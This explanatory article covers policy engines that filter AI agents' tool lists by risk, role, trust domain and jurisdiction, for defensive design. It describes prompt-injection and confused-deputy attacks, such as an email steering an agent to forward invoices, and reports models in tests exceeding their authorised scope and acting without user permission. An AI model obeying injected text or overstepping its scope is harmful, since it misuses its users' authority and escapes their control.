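# Policy-based access control for AI agents' tools: filtering by risk class, role, trust domain and jurisdiction

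## AI agents, tool lists and access control

Policy-based access control for AI agents' tools uses written rules to determine which tools an agent can see and use. Software outside the AI model evaluates these rules. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a person by calling tools, which are functions, online services or other agents that it uses to read data or act. The agent's planner, usually a language model, decides which tools to call and in what order. The surrounding software gives the planner a tool list to choose from, containing each tool's name, description and input format.

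A policy engine, the software that evaluates the rules, can shorten an agent's tool list before the planner receives it. For each tool, it can check the risk class, which grades the harm that using the tool could do, and the caller's role, a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person or an agent. It can also check the tool's trust domain, a set of systems under one authority's identity and security rules, and the jurisdiction whose law applies. The tools that pass every check for a given request at a given moment form the permitted tool set.

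Organisations have long applied such rules to employees and ordinary programs, but agents make this harder. An ordinary program's code fixes its sequence of calls, so a reviewer can work out in advance which services it will contact. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research from 2024 to 2026, points out that an agent composes this sequence while it runs, from text that mixes its user's instructions with whatever it has found along the way. The supply of tools is also large. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

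### One turn of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The software that hosts the agent first puts the tool list and the user's request into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model then produces a structured call containing the name of a tool, such as an email search, and arguments for it, such as the event's name and a range of dates. The host software, not the model, executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model then proposes the next call, perhaps to retrieve a message and later to write to local storage, until it has an answer.

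A policy can apply at two points in this loop. A listing check determines whether a tool appears in the tool list. A call check examines a proposed call and its arguments before the call runs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. The client (the software on the agent's side) sends one request, `tools/list`, to find out which tools a server offers and another, `tools/call`, to have the server run one. In the sample exchange in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a list with a tool named `get_weather`, a one-line description and an input format that requires a location. The client then calls `get_weather` for New York and receives a line of text with the temperature and conditions.

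The protocol allows a listing check based on the caller's authorisation. A server may, for example, return only the tools that the permissions in the caller's credential cover, but the list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. The version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July has no protocol-level session; each request is self-contained and includes the client's identity and capabilities. A server can therefore hide a mail-sending tool from a caller who lacks permission to send. Hiding the tool because the agent has just opened a message from a stranger would require a change to the caller's credential or filtering by the client's own software.

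Tool lists can also become outdated. The sample response in the Model Context Protocol's specification has a cache lifetime of five minutes. If an administrator withdraws a permission during that time, the client may keep using the old list.

### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a person asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The mail service offers tools to read, send and delete messages, and the host software loads all three because they come as a package. Under least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security, a program should have no more authority than its task requires, so this agent should have only the reading tool.

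The two surplus tools become dangerous once someone other than the user can influence the planner. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to steer the agent away from its user's instructions by placing text in material the agent reads. A message in the inbox might tell the agent to forward recent invoices to an outside address and then delete the message. The model receives this text in the same context as the user's request, with nothing that reliably separates the two. In Surapani and colleagues' account, the user gave the agent authority to read the message, but the agent also took instructions from it.

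An AI agent can become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that another party tricks into misusing it. In a case that Surapani and colleagues work through, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox that the attacker cannot access. One message contains an instruction to cause a side effect, such as a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential, correctly authenticates its caller and executes the transfer, because it cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the call.

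The damage depends more on the authority the agent has at that moment than on how cleverly the text is written. If the email agent had only the reading tool, the same message could still distort the summary, but the agent could not forward or delete anything.

Malicious text is hard to filter out because agents often need to follow instructions that they find during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, discovers that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, because the agent learns from it how to use the tool. A useful adjustment differs from an attack in the origin of the text and the size of the change it causes, but an agent seldom has reliable information about origin.

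Least privilege is hard to apply to AI agents because their tasks keep changing. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent whose user first asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745 and then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent needs write access to one text box for the comment and no write access for the summary. A person or system therefore has to work out the right permissions for each request, possibly with untrusted text already in the agent's context.

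Nor does a task determine a single set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Every permission in the hosted plan may be indispensable to that plan and still be unnecessary for the report. They therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that reach goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions available under the current grant. The planner should look for a plan

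$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

A shortened tool list pushes the planner in this direction, since it is unlikely to build a plan around a tool it has never seen. But if the list omits a tool the task needs, the planner won't find an adequate plan, and someone has to grant access to more tools or accept a lesser result.

### Roles, attributes and the XACML division of labour

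Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people or programs. Anyone with the support assistant role, for instance, may read tickets and answer customers. Administrators like its simplicity, but Surapani and colleagues consider it too coarse for decisions about individual calls, because what a support assistant should be able to do depends on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the material.

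Attribute-based access control evaluates properties of the caller, the object, the action and the environment. A rule might let a support assistant read a ticket only if the ticket comes from the assistant's own region. Attributes can include the caller's role and a tool's risk class, trust domain and jurisdiction. This makes the rules flexible, but every attribute must come from a trustworthy source. If the policy engine has to learn the purpose of a call or the sensitivity of a document from the model, it relies on claims from the component it is supposed to restrain. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of each call, and other access control models for delegation and data flow.

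The usual way of organising such decisions comes from the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), which the standards organisation OASIS first ratified in 2003. In XACML, a policy enforcement point intercepts a request and sends it to a policy decision point, which corresponds to the policy engine. The decision point evaluates the request against stored policies, fetching any missing attributes, and returns a decision. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. Administrators write the policies through a separate component, so they can change a rule without rewriting every application that depends on it.

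XACML defines four decisions: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. "Not applicable" means that no policy covers the request. "Indeterminate" means that the engine found a relevant rule but could not evaluate it, for example because an attribute was missing. Neither decision settles whether the enforcement point should allow access, so the system needs a rule for these cases. Under default deny, the system refuses any request that no policy explicitly permits, so agents cannot use a new tool that nobody has yet graded. A policy can also attach an obligation to its decision, such as logging the access, which the enforcement point must carry out.

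The enforcement point for an agent's tools can be the host software, the tool's own server or a gateway between them. At that point, the policy engine can determine both whether a caller may see a tool and whether it may call that tool with specific arguments.

### The levels of privilege

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer can limit an agent's privilege. Their scheme is conceptual, and they note that the field lacks agreed criteria for evaluating least-privilege mechanisms. The scheme still shows how much of the problem a listing check can address, as the email agent illustrates.

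| Level | What the limit governs | Email example | Reach of a listing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the planner sees | Only the reading tool appears | Full |
| Call | Whether the current step requires the tool | The agent stops reading mail once it has the messages it needs | None while the tool stays on the list |
| Argument | The object, recipient, query, file path or amount | The agent reads this morning's messages only | None, unless separate tools carry separate limits |
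| Returned data | How much of the output reaches the model | Software removes card numbers from the messages | None |
| Delegation | How much authority a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that translates messages cannot send any | Partial, if the sub-agent's own tool list passes through the check |

How precisely a listing check can limit an agent depends on how finely the tools divide the work. If one mail tool both saves and sends drafts, the check must allow both actions or neither. With a separate tool for each action, the check can list only the drafting tool, which removes the need to restrict a combined tool's arguments. Surapani and colleagues consider a shorter list an incomplete control on its own, because each remaining tool keeps its full power and nobody examines what the agent does with it.

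One advantage of a listing check over a call check is that hiding a tool also keeps its description out of the planner's context. Whoever runs a tool writes its description, and a malicious description can contain instructions to the planner. A call check runs only after the planner has processed the description.

Leaving a tool off the list does not by itself prohibit an agent from using it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the availability of a tool (what an agent can invoke) from authorisation (what it may do). A planner can produce the name of an unlisted tool if the name appeared in an earlier list or an injected message. A server that still has the tool will run it unless another check refuses the call.

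Limits can also disappear between components that each work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail, and the mail service, which validates that credential properly, would deliver to Bob as well. They state the condition that this breaks as

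$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Here $P$ is the policy that the user approved, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is the set of all effects that they allow. The function $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's own vocabulary, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects that the policy permits. A delivery to Bob is in the set on the left side of the condition but not in the set on the right. A listing check could restore the condition only by withholding the sending tool, which would also prevent Alice from getting her summary. A check on the recipient and the content restores the condition and still lets Alice get her summary.

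Some limits apply to several calls together. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already reserved or bought. Similarly, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents. Zhou and Zhang assign this problem to information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and where it may go. They sort the field into four families, and the other three specify policies, establish identity and delegation, and enforce rules on actions and resources. A listing check uses policies and identities to restrict actions, but it does not track the data afterwards.

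### Why enforcement sits outside the model

A developer could write all these limits into the model's instructions or train the model to respect them. Surapani and colleagues accept that training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions, and they treat it as a first filter ahead of external checks. They object to relying on it alone because a model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its compliance on every possible input, and it produces no evidence of a policy decision for an auditor to examine.

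Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with a hardware protection that stops a processor from executing data as code. Other defences can build on that protection because it works every time. A model that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one in a hundred would succeed is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

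Good behaviour in one version of a model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model also went ahead with tasks in these tests without asking the user's permission.

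A policy engine that applies fixed rules makes the same decision on the same request whatever an attacker has written into the context, provided that the engine's inputs do not come from there. However, it has less information on which to base that decision. Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off across the possible enforcement points. Those close to the model have more information about the task but less power to block an action, while those close to the resource can block it firmly but have little information about what the user wanted.

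The engine also depends on correct facts about each tool. Tools in the Model Context Protocol can carry annotations that describe their behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An annotation from an unknown server that marks a tool as harmless is therefore not enough to determine the tool's risk class. Someone other than the server's provider has to assign the risk class and revise it when the tool changes.

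## Formal models: how four checks produce one permitted tool set

Let $T$ be all the tools that an agent's host software could offer, and let $q$ be a request, which includes the user, the agent, the task and the circumstances at that moment. Each check is a function that takes a tool $t$ and the request $q$ and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The risk check, for instance, returns 1 if the tool's risk class is no higher than the limit for this request. The permitted tool set contains the tools for which all four checks return 1:

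$$P(q) = \{\, t \in T : c_{\text{risk}}(t,q) = c_{\text{role}}(t,q) = c_{\text{trust}}(t,q) = c_{\text{jur}}(t,q) = 1 \,\}.$$

If $S_{\text{risk}}$ is the set of tools that pass the risk check, and the other three sets have the same meaning for their checks, then the permitted set is their intersection:

$$P(q) = S_{\text{risk}} \cap S_{\text{role}} \cap S_{\text{trust}} \cap S_{\text{jur}}.$$

Under this rule, a good result on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. A tool that processes data in the wrong country is not permitted, even if its risk class is very low. A policy engine that added up scores might permit it.

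*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to individual tool calls on a company's agent platform. Its engine permits a call only if eight conditions hold. Two concern the user's role and the agent's own list of allowed tools, and the others include the sensitivity of the data, the remaining budget and any human approval the call needs.

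### An HR request with eight tools

Suppose a German HR officer asks an agent to summarize an employee's leave record. For this request, company policy caps the risk class at medium, allows only tools run by the company or its contracted vendors, and requires processing in the EU. The host software has eight tools, and the company has given each one a risk class.

| Tool | Risk class | Role | Trust domain | Jurisdiction | Permitted |
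|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_policies` | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| `read_leave_record` | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| `summarise_eu` | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| `summarise_us` | pass | pass | pass | fail | no |
| `public_translator` | pass | pass | fail | pass | no |
| `update_salary` | fail | fail | pass | pass | no |
| `send_payment` | fail | fail | pass | pass | no |
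| `export_records` | fail | pass | pass | pass | no |

Five tools pass the risk check, six pass the role check, and seven pass each of the trust domain and jurisdiction checks. Only three tools pass all four checks, and these are enough to find the leave rules, read the record and write the summary.

Without the jurisdiction check, the list would include `summarise_us`. Without the trust-domain check, it would include `public_translator`, and without the risk check, `export_records`. Dropping the role check would change nothing here, because both tools that fail it also fail the risk check. But if the company raised the risk cap to high, only the role check would keep `update_salary` and `send_payment` off the officer's list.

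### Adding, reordering and skipping checks

A fifth check, such as one on working hours, would replace $P(q)$ with $P(q) \cap S_{\text{hours}}$. This is a subset of $P(q)$, so a new check can remove tools but never add them. The order of the checks doesn't affect the set, because a tool is permitted exactly when it passes all of them.

Tripathi and colleagues prove these properties for policies that cover more than tools. When two of their policies apply together, the combined policy takes the intersection of the tool sets and data scopes, the stricter security profile and the smaller budget. It also requires human approval if either policy does. They show that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that satisfies both, so it keeps every tool that both allow.

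Adding a rule inside a check, unlike adding another check, can enlarge the permitted set. If an administrator adds a rule to the role check that lets HR officers change salaries, $S_{\text{role}}$ grows and the permitted set may grow too. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proves that extra restrictions cannot widen what its policy layer allows, and explicitly excludes new permit rules from that result.

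The engine can stop checking a tool after its first failure, since one failure is enough to exclude it. Running all four checks on all eight tools takes 32 evaluations. Stopping at the first failure takes 22 if the engine checks risk, role, trust domain and jurisdiction in that order, and 25 in the reverse order.

Stopping at the first failed check saves evaluations but loses information. In the 22-evaluation version, `update_salary`, `send_payment` and `export_records` all have the same result, a failed risk check. The engine doesn't run the role check on them, so a later auditor can't see that the first two would also fail it and that a higher cap would give the officer only `export_records`. The order of the checks also affects the recorded reason. If the engine checks roles before risk, it records a role failure for `update_salary`.

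Tripathi and colleagues give an algorithm that stops at the first failed condition and a code sketch that evaluates every condition before deciding. The two can disagree on calls that need human approval. The algorithm always refuses a call that fails the role condition. The sketch sends any failed call to a human if the tool requires approval, even if the failed condition was the user's role. An approver could then receive a payment request from an officer who has no right to make payments. To avoid this, the engine should ask for approval only when all other conditions are met.

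### Permit rules, forbid rules and default deny

Administrators usually write checks as rules in a policy language. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses for agents' tools, has permit rules and forbid rules. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine refuses a request if any forbid rule applies. If none does, it allows the request if at least one permit rule applies and otherwise refuses it (default deny). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same treatment for tool calls, with conditions that can refer to a call's parameters and the user's access token.

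Cedar distinguishes an implicit denial, where no rule permits the request, from an explicit denial, where a rule forbids it. The user sees the same result, but the difference matters when someone edits the rules. A newly installed tool that no rule mentions is implicitly denied, and adding a single permit rule makes it available. An explicit denial stays in force however many permit rules the administrator adds. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, compares forbid rules to guardrails. In its example, one rule lets users create task lists and another forbids interns from doing so, so Cedar refuses an intern who tries.

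Permit rules are alternatives, so they don't produce an intersection on their own. Suppose an administrator writes four permit rules for the HR example, one for each check. Cedar allows a request if any one of them applies. Every tool in the table passes at least one check, so all eight would reach the officer, including `send_payment`.

The administrator can restore the intersection with either a single permit rule that contains all four conditions, or one broad permit rule and four forbid rules, each of which excludes the tools that fail one check. With complete information about every tool, both versions permit the same three tools.

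The two versions differ when a fact is missing. If a rule refers to an attribute that the tool doesn't have, Cedar reports an error and ignores that rule. Suppose nobody has recorded where a new summariser processes data. In the first version, the engine ignores the only permit rule, and default deny excludes the tool. In the second, it ignores the forbid rule about jurisdiction, and the broad permit rule still applies, so the engine permits the summariser. A typo in an attribute name can have the same effect. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives the example of a rule that refers to a nonexistent attribute, `pwner`, instead of `owner`.

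Cedar's designers considered refusing every request for which some rule produced an error. They decided against it because adding one faulty rule to 100 working ones might suddenly make an application refuse everything. Their engine returns a list of errors with its decision, so an application can still refuse when a rule fails. Refusing seems the better choice for a tool list that relies on forbid rules for its restrictions, since a missing tool usually does less harm than an unwanted one.

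### Missing and wrong attributes

Someone may also leave out an attribute on purpose. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, imagine an organisation in which nobody may review a document by a person of the same nationality. For a document by an Austrian, one possible rule refuses Austrians and permits everyone else. This rule refuses a reviewer with both Austrian and French nationality, but the reviewer can gain access by hiding the Austrian one. Another possible rule permits only French reviewers, so hiding a nationality never helps.

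They call a policy resistant if withholding information cannot turn a refusal into a permission. For requests $q$ and $q'$, where $q'$ contains only some of the attributes in $q$, a resistant policy $p$ satisfies

$$q' \subseteq q \ \text{ and } \ p(q') = \text{permit} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p(q) = \text{permit}.$$

Their software searches for counterexamples and, if it finds none, tries to prove that the policy is resistant. Any result it reaches is correct, but it sometimes fails to reach one in a reasonable time.

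A resistant rule can still be wrong. The second rule permits the reviewer with two nationalities even if both are on record, which violates the organisation's policy. The jurisdiction check has the same problem. A summariser might run in Frankfurt but send overflow work to Virginia. A rule that permits tools with a processing site in the EU is resistant but would admit this summariser. A rule that refuses tools with any site outside the EU would correctly refuse it only if the provider disclosed the Virginia site.

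One solution is to give a tool a separate attribute once somebody has verified that all its processing stays in the EU, and to permit only tools with this attribute. This rule is simple and safe against omissions, because a tool without the attribute is refused, but it depends on the verification being correct.

The engine can handle unknown values by letting each check return 1, 0 or unknown. A tool that fails any check is excluded, even if another check returns unknown. If a tool passes three checks and the fourth returns unknown, the overall result is unknown, and default deny excludes the tool. *PTaCL* (2011), which introduced the policy language that Griesmayer and Morisset analyse, suggests that the engine could also report which attributes are missing so another component can try to fetch them. For a tool list, that component would need to fetch attributes only for tools that have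 not already failed a check.

A wrong value is harder to detect than a missing one. If somebody records the EU as the processing location of `summarise_us`, the tool passes all four checks and nothing in the engine signals a problem. Tripathi and colleagues separate this risk from mistakes in the decision itself. With $c$ for the true facts and $\hat{c}$ for the facts that the engine receives,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe call allowed}) \le \Pr(\hat{c} \neq c) + \Pr(\text{unsafe call allowed} \mid \hat{c} = c).$$

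Proofs about intersections concern only the last term.

Tripathi and colleagues compared their eight-condition engine with a simpler one that used only roles and a list of allowed tools. The workload contained 842 unsafe actions and 1,094 safe ones. The eight-condition engine intervened in 798 of the unsafe actions (94.8%), by refusing them, asking for approval or redirecting the agent, while the simpler engine intervened in 565 (67.1%). The eight-condition engine also intervened in 46 safe actions, compared with 23 for the simpler engine. Task completion was lower with the eight-condition engine (86.9% compared with 90.7%), and the median decision took longer (71 milliseconds compared with 38). Tripathi and colleagues attribute the 44 unsafe actions it missed to wrong or incomplete facts, such as missing tool metadata and mislabelled documents.

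The comparison's design favours their engine. They define an unsafe action as one that violates any of their policy conditions, and the simpler engine doesn't test most of those conditions. They also built the workload themselves and report no uncertainty intervals. The experiment does show that an engine with sound rules still lets some violations through when its facts are wrong, and it gives a rough idea of how much the extra conditions reduce speed and completed work.

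### The user's role, the agent's role and the credential

The role check in the HR example used the officer's role, but the agent has a role too, and its calls carry a credential that the tools' servers accept. Millstone and colleagues give each of these a different function. The data owner's policy grants access, and a second policy, specific to the agent, can only narrow that grant. The credential sets the outer limit, because a server will not execute a call that the credential doesn't cover.

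Applied to whole tools, their model gives another intersection. Let $O(u)$ be the tools that the owner's policy grants to user $u$, let $A(g)$ be the tools that the policy for agent $g$ leaves available, and let $C$ be the tools that the credential can reach. The tools that pass are then

$$S_{\text{role}} = O(u) \cap A(g) \cap C.$$

Suppose the HR department shares one agent. Because payroll staff also use it, its role and its credential both cover all eight tools. The officer's role covers six, so the intersection contains six, as in the table.

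Suppose a developer configures the engine to check the agent's role instead of the officer's. All eight tools pass the role check, but the officer's tool list still contains the same three because the risk cap excludes `update_salary` and `send_payment` anyway. A tester who looked only at the list would not notice the error. If the company then raises the cap to high, the correct role check would add only `export_records`, for a total of four tools, but the faulty check permits six, and the officer can change salaries and make payments through the agent.

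The mistake can do harm even when it doesn't change the list. If the officer may read leave records for only one office and the agent may read them for the whole company, `read_leave_record` is on the list under either role, but under the agent's role it would return any employee's record.

The model depends on reliably knowing which agent is calling. Millstone and colleagues require the platform to attach the agent's identity outside the arguments that the agent writes, since otherwise an agent could avoid its own narrower policy. In their system, an agent without its own policy gets everything that the owner's policy grants. Default deny therefore protects the data from users and agents without a grant, but it doesn't narrow the access of an agent without its own policy. A company that wants every agent to have narrower access than its owner has to refuse agents without a policy.

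The same approach works when one agent delegates to another. Tripathi and colleagues give the sub-agent only the tools that both agents may use. Budgets need an additional rule because spending uses them up. If an agent with €100 left caps each of two sub-agents at €100, they can spend €200 between them. Tripathi and colleagues therefore require that the amounts reserved for sub-agents, plus whatever the first agent keeps, not exceed its remaining budget. A rule of this kind would also prevent the double purchase in Zhou and Zhang's example.

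### How much the permitted set protects

Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data tested a simplified version of the company's policy layer. They gave four language models 71 tasks in mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing workplace requests. All the agents in the main comparison had six data-handling rules in their prompts, and some also had the policy layer. A run failed if protected data entered the model's context, if the answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change went through.

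Failures fell from 57.6% of runs with the prompt alone to 0.2% with the policy layer. When each family of similar tasks had equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The share of runs that fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intentional, since the policy refused or held the requested operation in 12 of the 71 tasks. But on the 54 tasks that the policy allowed in a restricted form, only 71.7% of runs fulfilled the request.

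Little of this protection came from decisions about whole tools. A separate comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the layer's functions in stages. Controls that refused calls, narrowed queries and filtered out records prevented failures in 46.7% of runs. Removing sensitive fields from the remaining records raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and limiting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking sensitive patterns in free text raised it to 100%. Most failures in this test therefore involved data returned by a permitted call, which a correct tool list would not have prevented.

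### Rules about earlier steps

The four checks are based on who is asking, through which agent, for what task and with which tool. They don't account for what the agent has already done, which limits the rules they can enforce.

The HR officer's agent is allowed to use both `read_leave_record` and `search_policies`. Suppose a contracted vendor in the EU runs `search_policies` and logs every query. The agent calls `read_leave_record` and learns that the employee is having cancer treatment. It then searches the company's policies for leave rules on cancer treatment and includes the employee's name in the query. Both tools pass all four checks, but the vendor's log now contains health information about a named person. If the agent had searched before reading the record, the query could not have included that information.

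The company might want a rule that allows `search_policies` until the agent has read a leave record and forbids it afterwards. A check that depends only on the user, the agent, the task and the tool cannot enforce this rule. All four are the same before and after the agent reads the record, so the check returns the same answer both times. The company could remove `search_policies` altogether, but the agent would lose a harmless and useful search.

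Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general account of this limit. They describe a policy as a function

$$\pi(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \longrightarrow [0, 1],$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action and returns either 0 or 1. Of the eight example policies that they discuss, three depend on the agent alone, so an engine can evaluate them once before the task starts. The other five depend on earlier steps.

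Kaptein and colleagues propose that an engine keep a few values up to date, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and whether a human has given approval, so that it doesn't have to reread the whole history before each call. In the HR example, reading the leave record would raise the sensitivity value, and the engine would then refuse calls to tools outside the company. The host software or a call check has to apply this rule, because a Model Context Protocol server cannot adjust its tool list in this way.

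Some rules also require information about several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents act within their own permissions, and neither agent's history alone reveals the problem. The engine needs a shared record showing that the advisory agent has read data from its side and is now contacting the trading side.

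Their use of probabilities creates a new difficulty. They combine the results of all policies into one score,

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

If every policy returns 0 or 1, the score is 0 only when all of them return 0, which is the intersection rule again. With intermediate values, small probabilities add up. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a score of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65, so the engine may block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats violations as independent, although policies about the same data will often depend on the same facts. Kaptein and colleagues list policy interactions and the lack of data for calibrating the probabilities as open problems. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and two of them work at Kyvvu, a company that develops an engine of this kind.

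The argument that some rules need a history doesn't depend on those probabilities. Millstone and colleagues observed a case in their test where a rule would have needed one. Their policy layer hid an email field from an agent but still let the agent filter records by that field. The agent tried one filter after another and reported two matches for `@partner`, then one each for `yara` and `singh`. The policy allowed each query, and no response contained an address, but the counts together revealed part of what the field held. Millstone and colleagues suggest, but did not test, less precise counts, minimum group sizes and a limit on related queries as possible defences.

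## Law and practitioner reports: checking trust domain and jurisdiction

In the HR example, the company had already recorded who ran each tool and where the tool processed data. A company knows these facts about its own tools, but it has to find them out for tools that other organisations run, often from a provider that wants it as a customer.

Suppose a French hotel chain pays a contractor in the Philippines to answer its guests. One of the contractor's employees receives a complaint in French from a guest in Lyon and asks the chain's agent to translate it into English. The complaint contains the guest's name, the dates of her stay and an account of an allergic reaction. The agent could use a translation tool that an American company runs on servers in Frankfurt. Before adding the tool to the agent's list, the policy engine has to establish whose tool it is and whether the guest's data may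 be sent to it.

### Identifying another organisation's tool

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, received two proposals on this problem in 2026. Both are Internet-Drafts by individuals, not standards. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months, and the expiry dates on these two (16 September and 5 October 2026) have passed.

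*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes a trust domain as a scope of policy and governance under common administration or a federation agreement. Two companies can therefore share a domain, and one company can have several. Each interaction between agents in a domain still needs its own authentication and authorisation, because membership doesn't establish trust between them.

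Each domain chooses its trust anchors, the keys or certificates from which it starts when it verifies somebody else's credentials. To identify the translation tool, the hotel chain's gateway would go through these steps:

1. It finds the tool's name and address in a directory. King and colleagues recommend treating such an entry as untrusted until the later steps confirm it.
2. It asks for the tool's credential and checks that the issuer's signature leads back to a trust anchor the chain accepts. It also checks that the credential has neither expired nor been revoked.
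3. It has the tool prove that it holds the matching private key, for instance by signing a random challenge. An impostor could copy the credential but couldn't pass this test.
4. It authenticates itself to the tool in the same way.

The gateway has now identified the organisation responsible for the tool. The chain must decide separately, in advance, whether that organisation should receive a guest's complaint, and write the decision into its policy.

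Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, puts more information into the name. One of his examples is `agents://Acme.Ekonomi.Fakturahanterare_SE@v3`, the third generation of an invoice handler in Acme's finance department, with Sweden as its jurisdiction. But he forbids agents to trust each other based on a name. The caller must verify the other agent's certificate, check that its scope and seniority cover the operation, and log the result.

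A valid certificate for that name proves that an issuer approved a name ending in `SE`, but not that the agent runs in Sweden. Similarly, Larsson says a certificate confirms who an agent is but not that its code is what its owner intended, so he requires separate evidence about how more sensitive agents were built. A processing location needs separate evidence for the same reason.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

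The support agent holds a token from the hotel chain's identity system that lets it read complaints, look up bookings and send email. If the agent passed this token to the translation tool, anyone who broke into the tool could use it to do the same. The translation company might also reject the token, since it comes from another domain.

King and colleagues place a gateway at the boundary between the domains. The agent sends the gateway its own token, called the subject token, and a description of the action it is requesting. The gateway checks the policy and asks an authorisation server to exchange the token for one that works in the other domain. The exchange uses OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an established IETF specification. For the complaint, the new token might last ten minutes and cover only the translation of text. The tool receives only this token, not the agent's broader one.

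King and colleagues want such tokens to last minutes or hours, and they forbid reuse for unrelated operations unless a policy explicitly permits it. The call also has to include who asked for the task, which agents passed it on, and what limits apply. With this information, the payment service in Surapani and colleagues' invoice case could have detected the read-only limit and refused the transfer.

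The system also needs a rule for when it can't check whether a credential has been revoked, for example during a network failure. King and colleagues suggest rejecting the credential where security matters most, but allow lower-risk systems to accept it, log the event and verify the credential later. Accepting an unchecked credential departs from default deny, and would be a poor choice for the complaint, which contains health information, even if the company had given its translation tool a low risk class.

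A narrow token limits what the agent can do at the translation company and what a thief could do with the token, but not what the company does with the text. The company could accept a correctly scoped request in Frankfurt and then send the complaint to a subcontractor in Virginia.

### Why a tool's own description is not evidence

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of the Model Context Protocol in which each tool comes with a machine-readable description of its security properties. The paper's sample tool, which answers questions about sales figures, has the sensitivity level "internal", and only users from one named organisation may reach it through an agent. Its description also lists the permitted roles and allows long-term storage of the results but not their use for training models.

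A policy engine could test all these fields directly. But like the protocol's existing annotations, they are the provider's own claims, so somebody else has to verify them.

Hou and colleagues assign this job to a registry, which is supposed to admit only verified components. A provider must register its tool and disclose who operates it, how sensitive it is and which compliance limits apply. The tool then receives a digital credential that other systems can check, so trust comes from this process and not from the contents of a request.

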